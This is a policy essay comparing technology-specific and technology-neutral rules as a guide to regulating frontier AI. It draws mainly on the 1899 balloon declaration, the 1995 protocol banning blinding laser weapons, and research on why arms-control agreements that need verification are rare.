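# Technology-specific and technology-neutral rules for governing advanced AI

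## The two kinds of rule, and how to tell whether one has held up

Laws that deal with technology take two broad forms. A technology-specific rule names a device, technique or technical measure, either to define what the rule covers or to set out what people must do. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons is an example. A technology-neutral rule names a purpose, an effect or a relationship, and applies whatever technology people use. Product liability law makes producers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, and it applies to ladders and cars alike. Data protection law governs how organisations handle information about people, whether they keep it in a filing cabinet or a data centre.

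A manufacturer can usually tell easily whether a rule that names a device applies to its product. But engineers may later produce the same harm by other means, which the rule doesn't cover. A rule that names a purpose can still cover the harm when the device changes, though people may not know what the rule requires until a court or regulator interprets it.

Governments now face this choice over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though laws define them in different ways. A model is the trained core of an AI product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as an architecture and its trained parameters, the numerical values set by training, and a system as the model together with other components, such as the user interface. Some laws identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic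 operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is easy to measure and serves as a proxy for the danger that lawmakers care about. Laws of this kind are only a few years old, so the best available evidence on how each form of rule ages comes from weapons treaties, liability law and data protection law, which have been through decades of technical change.

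### Trigger and duty

A rule has a trigger, which determines whom or what it covers, and a duty, which is what the people covered must do or avoid. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope further, into what it regulates, who must obey, where it applies and when. The trigger and the duty can each name a technology or not, which gives four combinations.

| | Duty names a technology | Duty is neutral |
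|---|---|---|
| **Trigger names a technology** | Blinding laser protocol: for lasers designed to blind, no use and no transfer | Frontier AI law: for models above a set amount of training compute, a general duty to assess and reduce severe risks |
| **Trigger is neutral** | Some signature laws: for anyone who wants an electronic signature to have legal force, one prescribed kind of cryptography | Product liability: for any defective product, compensation to the injured |

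In a ban, the trigger and the duty are nearly the same, because the duty is to avoid what the trigger names. The laser protocol is also a mixture, since it names both a device (the laser) and an effect (permanent blindness). It doesn't cover a weapon that blinds by other means or a laser built to measure distance.

A rule's trigger and duty can become outdated at different speeds, as Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, shows with an example in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). Suppose a law requires every vehicle on sale to have ABS, a particular braking technology. Lawmakers can easily make the duty fairer to rival brakes by requiring instead that every road vehicle stop from a given speed within a given distance on a road under a given depth of water. But a car with poor brakes that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit would break this law even though it saved lives. Lawmakers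 can make the duty more abstract by forbidding any vehicle to have a harmful collision with a stationary object, but Bennett Moses can still imagine vehicles that such a law would treat badly or miss. The most abstract version would require everyone to act so as to preserve human life. Inventions could not make that law obsolete, but it wouldn't lead any car maker to change a design.

The rewriting up to that last step changes only the duty. The trigger still refers to vehicles, so even the neutral version does not cover a machine that carries people but is not obviously a vehicle. Neutrality is therefore a matter of degree, and a rule that looks neutral in what it requires may still apply only to a particular technology.

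### Precision is a separate question

People often confuse this contrast with the one between precise rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a precise rule in advance, as with a speed limit. A court or regulator settles the content of a standard, such as "reasonable care", case by case after the event. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the economics of choosing between them. Precise rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out the answers beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who judges them later. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

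A precise rule therefore has to be applied enough times before it saves time overall. If it takes 10,000 more hours to write than a standard and saves five hours each time somebody applies it, it breaks even after 2,000 applications. If the technology changes after 1,000, lawmakers must rewrite the rule when it has saved only half the extra hours spent writing it. Fast technical change thus weakens the case for precision, unless the rule applies to many cases before the technology changes.

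A rule can be precise or vague whether or not it is technology-neutral. A noise limit in decibels is precise and technology-neutral, as is Bennett Moses's stopping-distance rule, which sets a distance to the metre but doesn't specify the type of brake. A duty to operate lasers with reasonable care is technology-specific but vague, because courts must decide what reasonable care requires. So when a neutral law fails because nobody could tell what it required, the problem may be its vagueness, which a different neutral law could avoid. Kaplow similarly warns against confusing how complex a law is with whether its content is set before or after people act.

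The detail in a rule matters because it affects how well the rule fits its purpose. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive when it misses things that do. Lawyers often illustrate this with a ban on vehicles in a park. If the purpose is quiet, the ban is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive from its first day, because it keeps out vehicles that disturb no one and does nothing about a noisy crowd or a low-flying aeroplane. Lawmakers may accept this because park-keepers and drivers can apply the ban without argument. A ban on any noise that disturbs other visitors would fit the purpose better but cause more disputes.

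New technology then worsens the fit. Bennett Moses imagines silent "bubble cars" that hurt nobody, which the ban would cover, and noisy "hover cars" that fly above the park, which it might not. She sees these failures as different in kind from the original ones, which the lawmaker accepted for the sake of clarity or a political compromise. Nobody chose the new failures, and a lawmaker who had foreseen the hover car might have written a different rule.

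Attempts to define AI in law show how hard it is to achieve both fit and durability. Schuett tested existing definitions against six requirements. A definition should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The existing definitions clearly met only the flexibility requirement. Some are decades old and still apply, but they are broad enough to cover game-playing programs, and they are vague because they rely on the disputed notion of human intelligence. Schuett recommended dropping "AI" from the trigger and naming the main sources of risk instead. These might be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities.

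### What people mean by "technology neutrality"

Telecommunications and internet policymakers have praised technology neutrality for decades without agreeing on what it means. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) observed that its advocates use the term "in a number of divergent senses", and asked whether it is as desirable as people assume.

*Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) separates three meanings of technology neutrality. The first is the use of performance standards, where the regulator sets a result, such as a limit on radio interference, and companies choose how to reach it. The opposite is a design standard, which prescribes the equipment. The second meaning is that the same principles apply across an industry. The EU's 2002 telecoms framework did this when it put telephone, cable and mobile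 networks, which had previously had separate rules, under a single test of market power. The third is that regulators should let the market decide which technologies succeed. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) put this economic reading at the centre of European telecoms law.

Performance standards concern the duty a rule imposes, and common principles across an industry concern what triggers it, so both directly affect whether the rule survives technical change. The ban on picking winners is a view about industrial policy, and a law with neutral wording can still violate it. Maxwell and Bourreau give the example of radio spectrum licences that let operators use any technology. The engineers who divide the spectrum into channels have particular technologies in mind, and their choices about channel layout and interference limits largely determine what an operator can deploy.

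The two writers favour performance standards, with reservations. A small company can easily tell whether it has installed a required component, but may have to guess which technology would achieve a required result. Regulators may also spend more on checking results than on checking equipment. Where compliance is hard to verify and the possible harm is great, as at nuclear power plants, they think performance standards may be the wrong choice. That exception makes it harder to apply their general preference to frontier AI, where regulators also struggle to verify safety.

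According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Reed's later work distinguishes a rule that applies equally well whatever technology people use from a more ambitious kind that treats technologies alike and keeps working as new ones arrive. Bennett Moses makes nearly the same distinction and argues that drafting can often secure fair treatment among existing technologies, but not always for future ones. She adds that fair treatment may require a law to name a technology. For example, unsolicited faxes and unsolicited emails differ in what they cost, which arguably justifies tighter limits on faxes. She concludes that neutrality makes more sense as a property of a whole legal system, with its agencies, courts and law reform bodies, than of any one statute.

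*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) examines electronic signatures, the secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices in cybercrime, and concludes that legislation should be abstract enough to last but concrete enough to give people legal certainty. The right balance depends on the goal of the law, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room courts have to interpret. For frontier AI these criteria conflict, since the technology is highly turbulent, which favours abstract rules, but developers want to know now what they must do, which favours concrete ones. Koops recommends mixing the two kinds of rule, with lasting principles in one layer of law and details likely to become outdated in another, and reviewing them periodically.

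### How new technology unsettles law

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that new technology causes into four kinds. One is that an invention may need a special law, as railways did. Another is that people may be unsure how existing law applies to it. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a law that gave custody to the "mother" was clear. Afterwards, the word could mean either of two women. Better drafting could hardly have prevented this, because earlier lawmakers had no reason to distinguish birth mothers from genetic mothers.

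New technology may also leave a rule poorly matched to its aim, even when the rule is technology-neutral. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to discriminate based on disability and names no technology. When genetic tests began to reveal who might fall ill in future, it was doubtful that the Act protected those people, because the US Supreme Court read it as covering impairments that limit a person now. Congress filled the gap in 2008 with a separate law on genetic information.

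Lastly, a rule may become obsolete. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but Congress wrote it around digital tape, so it brought them nothing for the large amount of copying that moved to the internet. A rule can also still apply as written but stop serving its purpose. To protect the open range, several states in the American West let farmers recover for damage by straying cattle only if they had put up a proper fence, at a time when fencing large tracts was expensive. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, so farmers fenced their land and the laws no longer kept the range open. New devices can also make a rule harder to enforce, as radar detectors do by helping speeding drivers avoid the police.

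Not every invention needs a new law. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation, describes the call for new rules as a knee-jerk reaction and points out that contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs) have absorbed great social changes since Roman times. In this view, the first step is to establish whether there is a "regulatory disconnect", meaning that existing rules no longer govern current practice satisfactorily. According to Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, new technology can raise doubts about how a law applies and whether it still achieves its aims. It can also raise doubts that good wording cannot resolve, about which institution has the authority, competence and legitimacy to update the law.

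### Four tests of whether a rule has held up

Age alone is a poor measure of whether a rule has held up, because a law can last a century and accomplish nothing. Four questions give a fuller measure, and they apply to treaties as well as statutes.

A rule has reach if it still covers the harm that led lawmakers to write it. It loses reach when the harm moves to devices, people or places that its trigger doesn't cover, as happened when copying moved off digital tape. Over-inclusion, where the trigger comes to cover many harmless cases, also counts against the rule.

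Compliance is whether those a rule covers obey it. High compliance means little when the rule has poor reach, because a rule that covers almost nobody is easy to comply with.

Effect is whether the rule changed what people did. It is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires judging what would have happened without the rule. States may comply perfectly with a weapons ban that has no effect, because none of them wanted the weapon. The fencing statutes had the opposite fault, because farmers fully met the condition and the range closed.

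Upkeep is the cost of keeping the rule in working order. For a technology-specific rule, much of it is visible in amendments, updated lists and new protocols. A neutral rule may go unamended for decades while courts, agencies and companies spend heavily on working out how it applies, and that spending also counts as upkeep. Kaplow's analysis makes a related point, that a statute can be cheap to enact but expensive to use.

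### The balloon declaration

An early attempt to ban a weapon before it had seen much use shows how much the four answers can differ. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states declared that for five years they would not drop projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The declaration named a device and added a catch-all for devices nobody had yet built. William Crozier, an American delegate, had pressed for the time limit. He argued that the balloons of the day could not be steered or used to drop explosives with any accuracy, but that a better craft might one day make wars shorter, and states should not renounce it in advance.

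The declaration's wording covered new technology well. The Wright brothers flew four years later, and the catch-all easily covers a bomb dropped from an aeroplane. The declaration was less successful at binding states. Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan had all accepted the 1899 text, which lapsed after five years. A second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, to run until the end of a third, but by then airships were becoming practical weapons and those five powers stayed out. Britain and the United States ratified it. The declaration also applied only to wars between its parties, and stopped applying once a state outside it joined the fighting.

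The third conference never met, so the renewed declaration never expired. It formally remained law while Italian airmen bombed Ottoman forces in Libya in 1911, German airships raided English towns from 1915, and bombers burned Hamburg and Tokyo in the Second World War. Formal compliance was still close to perfect, because the declaration did not apply to any of those campaigns. Its effect is hard to detect. Nobody bombed a city from the air during the first five years, but by Crozier's account nobody yet had a craft that made it worth doing.

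The ban's only upkeep was one renewal, which took almost no drafting but lost much of the membership. The expiry date forced governments to decide again just as the weapon was becoming useful, and the powers most interested in the weapon declined to renew. A permanent ban might have kept them formally bound for longer, though they might have refused to sign one in 1899 or withdrawn from it later.

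The delegates of 1907 also tried neutral wording. The Hague rules on land war already prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns, and the conference added the words "by whatever means" to cover attack from the air without naming a device. This clause had far wider support among the great powers. Belligerents then disputed which towns counted as undefended, and neither text prevented the bombing of cities.

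## The ban on blinding laser weapons

In 1995, 96 years after the balloon declaration, states again banned a weapon before armies had made much use of it. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. This time the major military powers joined and have stayed. They already relied on lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so the negotiators had to ban blinding lasers without restricting those other uses.

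Even a low-energy laser can destroy a person's sight. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the eye focuses the beam onto a small point on the retina, making it about 100,000 times as intense. Wavelengths from roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres are the most dangerous because they pass through the front of the eye. Binoculars worsen the injury by gathering more light. Nobody can blink fast enough to escape a powerful beam, and goggles block only the wavelengths their makers expected.

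### How the ban came about

Sweden had argued for a ban since the 1970s. In 1986, it and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most others thought the weapons were science fiction, according to Doswald-Beck's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Doswald-Beck, a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), took part in the later negotiations.

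The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers studied whether armies were likely to get these weapons and what the weapons would do. At one meeting, participants compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that blindness was better than death. At the last, they discussed whether existing law prohibited blinding. A technology-neutral rule forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but the participants disagreed about whether blinding lasers violated it, and US Army lawyers had decided in 1988 that they did not. Most participants wanted a specific treaty rule. Sweden later explained why in a working paper, arguing that a general principle could not settle whether a particular new weapon was legal.

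In 1993, France requested a conference to review the CCW. The conference was mainly about landmines, but Sweden secured room on the agenda for new protocols. In August 1994, Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a draft. Sweden's was technology-specific and prohibited the use of laser beams against people to damage their eyesight. The ICRC's opened with a technology-neutral sentence, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", and dealt with lasers separately. Several governments told the ICRC that they could accept a ban on blinding with lasers, but not a ban on blinding weapons of unspecified type. A rule about the effect alone could not win consensus, so the negotiators named the device. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol and only the United States opposed one.

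Two weapons close to mass production then made the problem hard to ignore. In spring 1995 the Chinese arms maker Norinco displayed its ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. The sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes as a major application, and the specifications gave a range of two to three kilometres against the naked eye. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons. Its most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device that the army said could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). On 31 August 1995 the army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 working units and 25 training units, the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500.

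The next day Defense Secretary William Perry reversed American policy by prohibiting the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backing negotiations for a treaty. Human Rights Watch had exposed ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress had written to Perry in July. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, reports that Perry also found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon official, said that it made many people uncomfortable and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements" for it. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered an end to the LCMS programme, while its delegates in Vienna were settling the protocol's wording.

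The conference set aside four half-day sessions for lasers. A few states worked out the hardest compromise among themselves and presented it to the rest as the only possible one. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995, after its talks on landmines had broken down. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, after 20 states had accepted it.

### What the text covers

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) sets out the ban in two sentences. One prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision", and the other prohibits their transfer to any state or non-state entity.

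The phrase "specifically designed" came from Perry's policy, and the delegations disagreed about what it meant. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would exempt any weapon with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily". The American delegates said that a weapon would be covered even if blinding were only one of its functions, and the ICRC urged the delegations to write that reading into the text. The final version therefore covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

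Whether the ban applies still depends on what the weapon's designers intended, because the protocol sets no limit on power or wavelength. No delegation proposed a technical description, and the ICRC thought that one would be extremely difficult to write. The omission has helped the protocol to last, since it contains no numerical limit that new technology could make obsolete. But it also makes violations harder to prove, because an inspector could measure a laser's output without learning whether its designers meant it to blind.

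"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegates wanted the phrase so that armies could still use lasers against optical systems. A laser can burn out a camera without harming anyone's eyes, but a beam aimed at binoculars or a gunner's sight passes through the glass and blinds the person behind it. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, concluded that the law as written prohibited only lasers used against the naked eye, and campaigners at the conference thought the gap left blinding lasers practically unregulated.

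The protocol defines permanent blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured using both eyes. A person at that limit can see from 20 feet what a normally sighted person can see from 200. The United States had proposed the stricter figure of 20/400. John Marshall, an expert on laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against using any such figure. Acuity measures blur, which makes it suitable for assessing cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. The delegates kept the number because some wanted a way to establish violations and no other scale had international recognition. It is a poor proxy for serious disability because, read literally, it excludes a soldier who loses all sight in one eye but sees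 well with the other, and it ignores a narrowed field of view.

Article 2 goes beyond the ban and requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness whenever they use any laser system, including by training their troops. Britain and the United States had resisted a general prohibition on aiming lasers at eyes because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that governments should worry more about their own soldiers being blinded. Article 2 was the compromise, and it placed a duty of care on the state.

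Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". The last phrase appeared only in informal talks on the evening of 3 October. Doswald-Beck argues that this phrase can't excuse an attack on someone holding binoculars, since the blinding would be direct and deliberate.

The protocol does not ban production of the weapons. Ten states wanted to ban it, but four objected that this would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. An Austrian proposal that parties consult one another about compliance also lapsed for lack of time.

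### Four hard cases

A dazzler is a laser meant to overwhelm the eye briefly, for instance to make a driver stop at a checkpoint. Any laser that dazzles at long range can blind at a shorter one. The ZM-87's makers claimed it would flash-blind people at up to ten kilometres, several times the distance at which it injured the naked eye. Article 1 doesn't cover a weapon designed only to dazzle, even if it blinds someone who comes too close, though Article 2 obliges the state to guard against that. The ZM-87 fell within the ban largely because Norinco advertised the injuries, and it would have been much harder to classify if Norinco had advertised only dazzling.

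A rangefinder can be as dangerous as a weapon. Human Rights Watch describes a German teenager who suffered retinal bleeding in both eyes after a red flash from an American tank on manoeuvres 25 metres away. Article 1 does not cover rangefinders because they are designed to measure distance. If a soldier deliberately points one at an enemy's eyes, the injury is not incidental, so Article 3 does not excuse it, and an army that ordered or tolerated the practice could hardly claim to be taking all feasible precautions. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran declared in Vienna that the protocol prohibited all deliberate blinding. The United States objected to such statements. A US Army legal memorandum written that November maintained that the conference had outlawed blinding enemy soldiers en masse but not blinding an individual one. Perry rejected that reading in May 1996, after two members of Congress complained,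 but the dispute shows how much the protocol depends on good faith.

The ban doesn't cover high-energy lasers for shooting down drones, because they are designed to burn through the target, not to blind anyone. Article 2 still requires precautions for pilots and bystanders whom the beam or its reflections might reach. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that international law bans a laser built to blind a soldier but permits one that burns him to death, as long as its users obey the general laws of war.

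Protocol IV would not cover a weapon that blinded people with an intense lamp or a chemical spray, because neither is a laser. The ICRC's technology-neutral sentence would have covered both. Opponents of such a weapon would have to rely on other weapons treaties or on the rule against unnecessary suffering, and American lawyers had already concluded that blinding by laser was compatible with that rule.

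### The record since 1995

By March 2025 Protocol IV had 111 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. They include China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. Most of the states that worried the Pentagon most have not joined. In 1995 it named Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Of the five, only Iraq has joined even the parent convention.

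The Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, one of the two programmes that had alarmed the negotiators, and in 1996 Doswald-Beck reported signs that Norinco had withdrawn the other, the ZM-87, from sale. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, makes the stronger claim that no one has ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production is slightly overstated, since several American models existed as prototypes and Norinco had a product to display. Britain had also put a laser called the Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s. Press reports in 2003 said North Korean troops had aimed a laser, possibly a ZM-87, at American helicopters. That would imply an export, but nobody has confirmed the reports.

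Accusations of laser attacks have continued. In 1997 a Canadian pilot and an American naval officer reported eye injuries after flying near a Russian merchant ship off Washington state, though investigators could not establish the source. The United States complained in 2018 that lasers from China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured two airmen. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding members of a crew, and in 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a surveillance aircraft. China rejected all three complaints. These incidents fall outside the protocol because the alleged injuries were mostly temporary and the countries were not at war. Austria had proposed in Vienna that the ban also apply in peacetime, but the conference did not adopt its wording.

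Lasers have meanwhile become practical weapons for shooting down drones. At a 2023 meeting described in UNODA's *Office for Disarmament Affairs and UN Institute for Disarmament Research host event* (2023), the legal scholar Lauren Sanders noted that several states had tested them against drones and missiles. Israel disclosed in May 2025 that it had shot down drones with lasers in combat. In December 2025, its forces received Iron Beam, a more powerful system that also intercepts rockets. According to UNIDIR's *Exploring Directed Energy Weapons and the Implications of Their Use*, the CCW's members had held no structured debate on laser weapons other than blinding ones as of the 2023 meeting.

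### How it does on the four tests

The protocol is narrow, but it covers almost as much now as it did when it was adopted. It still bans the weapon that Sweden feared, and it has never covered non-laser blinding devices or lasers used against optical equipment. New technology could have widened these gaps, as it did in the rules on music copying when people moved from tape to the internet, but no army is known to have adopted another device for blinding people. High-energy lasers cause a different harm, which the negotiators did not set out to prevent.

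Compliance appears to be high, though the evidence is mostly that no violations are known. Parties may legally build and store the weapons, and nobody inspects them. The ban depends on whether a laser was designed to blind, which a government can decide in its own favor.

The evidence that the ban had an effect is better than for most weapons bans, and far better than for the balloon declaration. The United States had a working weapon, a signed contract and a $275 million procurement plan, and it cancelled the programme within five weeks of signing the contract. The Pentagon's spokesman said Perry wanted to lead by "swearing off" lasers intended to blind people. But the cancellation came before the conference had formally adopted the protocol, so the campaign and the negotiations deserve more credit than the finished text. The sequence in China was similar, but the motives are less clear.

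States have put little work into maintaining the protocol, partly through neglect. They have never amended it, although in 2001 they extended the parent convention to civil wars, a change that 90 states had accepted by March 2025. When the review conference closed in May 1996, the parties listed production, stockpiling, compliance and the definition of blindness as matters they might revisit. At a UNODA webinar in November 2022, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch suggested that fear of reopening negotiations had made it difficult even to discuss how the protocol was working. Another speaker, Peter Herby, thought states could address dazzling at a review conference without reopening the text.

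### Why it worked

Human Rights Watch credits stigma, and suggests that disgust at deliberate blinding may have restrained even states outside the treaty. The ICRC had encouraged that disgust with a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The best evidence for this explanation is that the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS even though the law did not require it to. Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that the system would survive a ban on weapons designed solely to blind, since its main purpose was to disrupt optics, and the protocol's exemption for optical equipment gave them another argument. If governments had cared only about the wording, they would probably have kept anti-optics lasers and relied on the exemption.

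Disgust at the weapons was easier to act on because they had so little military value. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke or dust weakens the beam, and the gunner often can't tell whether it has hit anything. Longer-range guided weapons already did much of the same job. The United States sent Stingray, a vehicle-mounted laser, to the Gulf War, but its troops never used it. Human Rights Watch had reason to play down the weapons' usefulness, but Pentagon officials also thought it was limited. The weapons still had some value. Earlier American studies had called tactical lasers "highly effective force multipliers", and the Marine Corps still wanted one in 1995.

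Rich armies also had more to lose if everyone owned such weapons. Their soldiers depended heavily on binoculars and sights, and the lasers would be light and, once mass-produced, cost about as much as a rifle. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that developed countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. By contrast, the powers that declined to renew the balloon ban in 1907 had expected to gain more than they lost from airships.

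States joined the protocol because it was drafted narrowly. Michael Matheson, who led the American delegation, told the 2022 webinar that limiting the protocol to permanent, serious blindness of unenhanced vision had helped to persuade reluctant states. They could sign without giving up laser rangefinders or laser-guided bombs. The same limits created the loopholes, so a stricter text probably could not have won the same members as quickly.

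Early timing also helped, because governments acted before armies had trained with the weapons or built plans around them. But the campaign of 1986 shows that a ban can come too early, since governments ignored the problem until companies were ready to sell the weapons. In the American case, perhaps a few months separated the point when the weapons were ready for sale from the point when the army would have begun to rely on them. A year later, the army might have had dozens of LCMS units in the field and officers ready to argue for keeping them.

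A single case can't show how much each of these factors contributed. Most plausibly, the weapons' low military value and the protocol's narrow wording meant that states gave up little by agreeing, and stigma then led them to honour the protocol's aim as well as its wording. If so, naming the device was useful mainly because blinding lasers were easy to distinguish from the lasers that armies wanted to keep.

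### A model for other bans?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, have made Protocol IV their leading precedent. Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) argues that the protocol halted American and Chinese development of blinding lasers without holding back lasers for other purposes. Human Rights Watch makes the same point, citing laser eye surgery, which became routine in the two decades after the ban. ICRC (2026) cites the protocol as proof of "how effective preventive regulation can be".

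Sceptics doubt that this success will transfer to autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, accepts that the laser ban succeeded and that autonomous weapons need new regulation, but argues that Human Rights Watch overlooks crucial distinctions between the two. Human Rights Watch does acknowledge in its memorandum that blinding lasers were one type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might, and it concludes that the need for a ban is greater. That may be right, but it also makes a ban harder to get, because states gave up blinding lasers partly on the ground that they could do without them.

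Another objection is that any ban on a named technology depends on the science of its time. Just Security argues that the case against blinding lasers assumed that blindness allows no recovery, and that advances in treatment are undermining this assumption. The protocol partly answers this objection by defining blindness as irreversible and uncorrectable, so the ban would no longer cover a weapon whose injuries doctors could reliably repair. An army would have to show that its victims could actually get such treatment, which would be difficult on a battlefield.

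The CCW still works by consensus, as it did in 1995 when it produced the laser protocol in under three weeks. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), its review conference failed to launch treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026 after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

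## Other arms limits tied to an object or a number

The laser protocol has lasted, but one ban is weak evidence about arms control in general. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the nuclear treaties of this century. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. By their ratings, 25 of the 44 wholly or mostly succeeded, three partly succeeded, six failed, three were short-lived and three collapsed after the Cold War. For three ancient rules, nobody knows whether armies obeyed. Scharre and Lamberth attribute only one result, that of an 1868 ban on small explosive projectiles, to technology overtaking the rule.

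These figures are not a success rate, because the list is a selection of notable attempts rather than a random sample. One entry combines six treaties on nuclear testing, while the Outer Space Treaty accounts for two entries. The list also omits some talks that produced nothing, such as a 1932 conference on the size of armies. Several of the successes, including the bans on weapons on the Moon and nuclear weapons on the seabed, prohibited things that few states wanted to do.

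Scharre and Lamberth conclude that restraint depends on how useful states think a weapon is compared with how horrible they think it is. It also depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armies can keep to it in wartime, whether each side can see what the others are doing, and how many states must agree. Whether a limit was legally binding made little difference. Countries at war broke binding treaties, while the United States and the Soviet Union, without signing any agreement, held back from building large numbers of neutron bombs. The laser protocol is a typical success by these criteria, since it drew a clear line around a weapon of modest value.

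Complete bans also did better than rules that allowed a weapon for some purposes. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarine crews to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. This meant surfacing, where an armed merchant ship could ram or shell the submarine and even an unarmed one could radio its position to a warship. All sides gave up the rule during the Second World War. Its wording still applied to submarines, but technology had made it dangerous to obey. Technical change therefore weakened arms limits more than the single "superseded" entry suggests.

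### Why checking makes agreements rare

Most of the survey's entries are agreements that states managed to reach. Far more often they arm without any agreed limits, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace this to the problem of checking compliance. In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. If we leave out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the promise holds without inspections when

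[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival's spies and satellites detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses if caught. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose that λ is 0.2, G is 3, k is 0.1 and S is 1. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the rival detects half of all unfinished attempts, the chance of losing the deal is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because S is 1, the expected loss is also 0.6, which is more than the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the rival detects only a tenth, the expected loss falls to 0.28 and cheating becomes worthwhile.

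Inspections can raise the odds of detecting cheating to any level, but they also reveal information that would help the inspecting state in a war. States can therefore agree to inspections only if the inspected state can safely allow the minimum access needed to deter cheating. Iraq, for example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Earlier scholars attributed the scarcity of arms control to domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks can block a treaty mainly because no inspection scheme is both strict enough to satisfy them and safe enough for the other side.

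The same inequality may explain why the laser protocol has managed without inspectors, since armies had little to gain from cheating. Few treaties have inspectors. Apart from nuclear agreements, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms control agreements since 1945 with verification requirements, one on chemical weapons and the other, now abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe.

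A numerical limit should make compliance easier to check, because anyone with access can weigh a shell or measure a ship. Training-compute thresholds are also numerical, and three arms agreements show how states have responded to such limits.

### The 400-gram projectile

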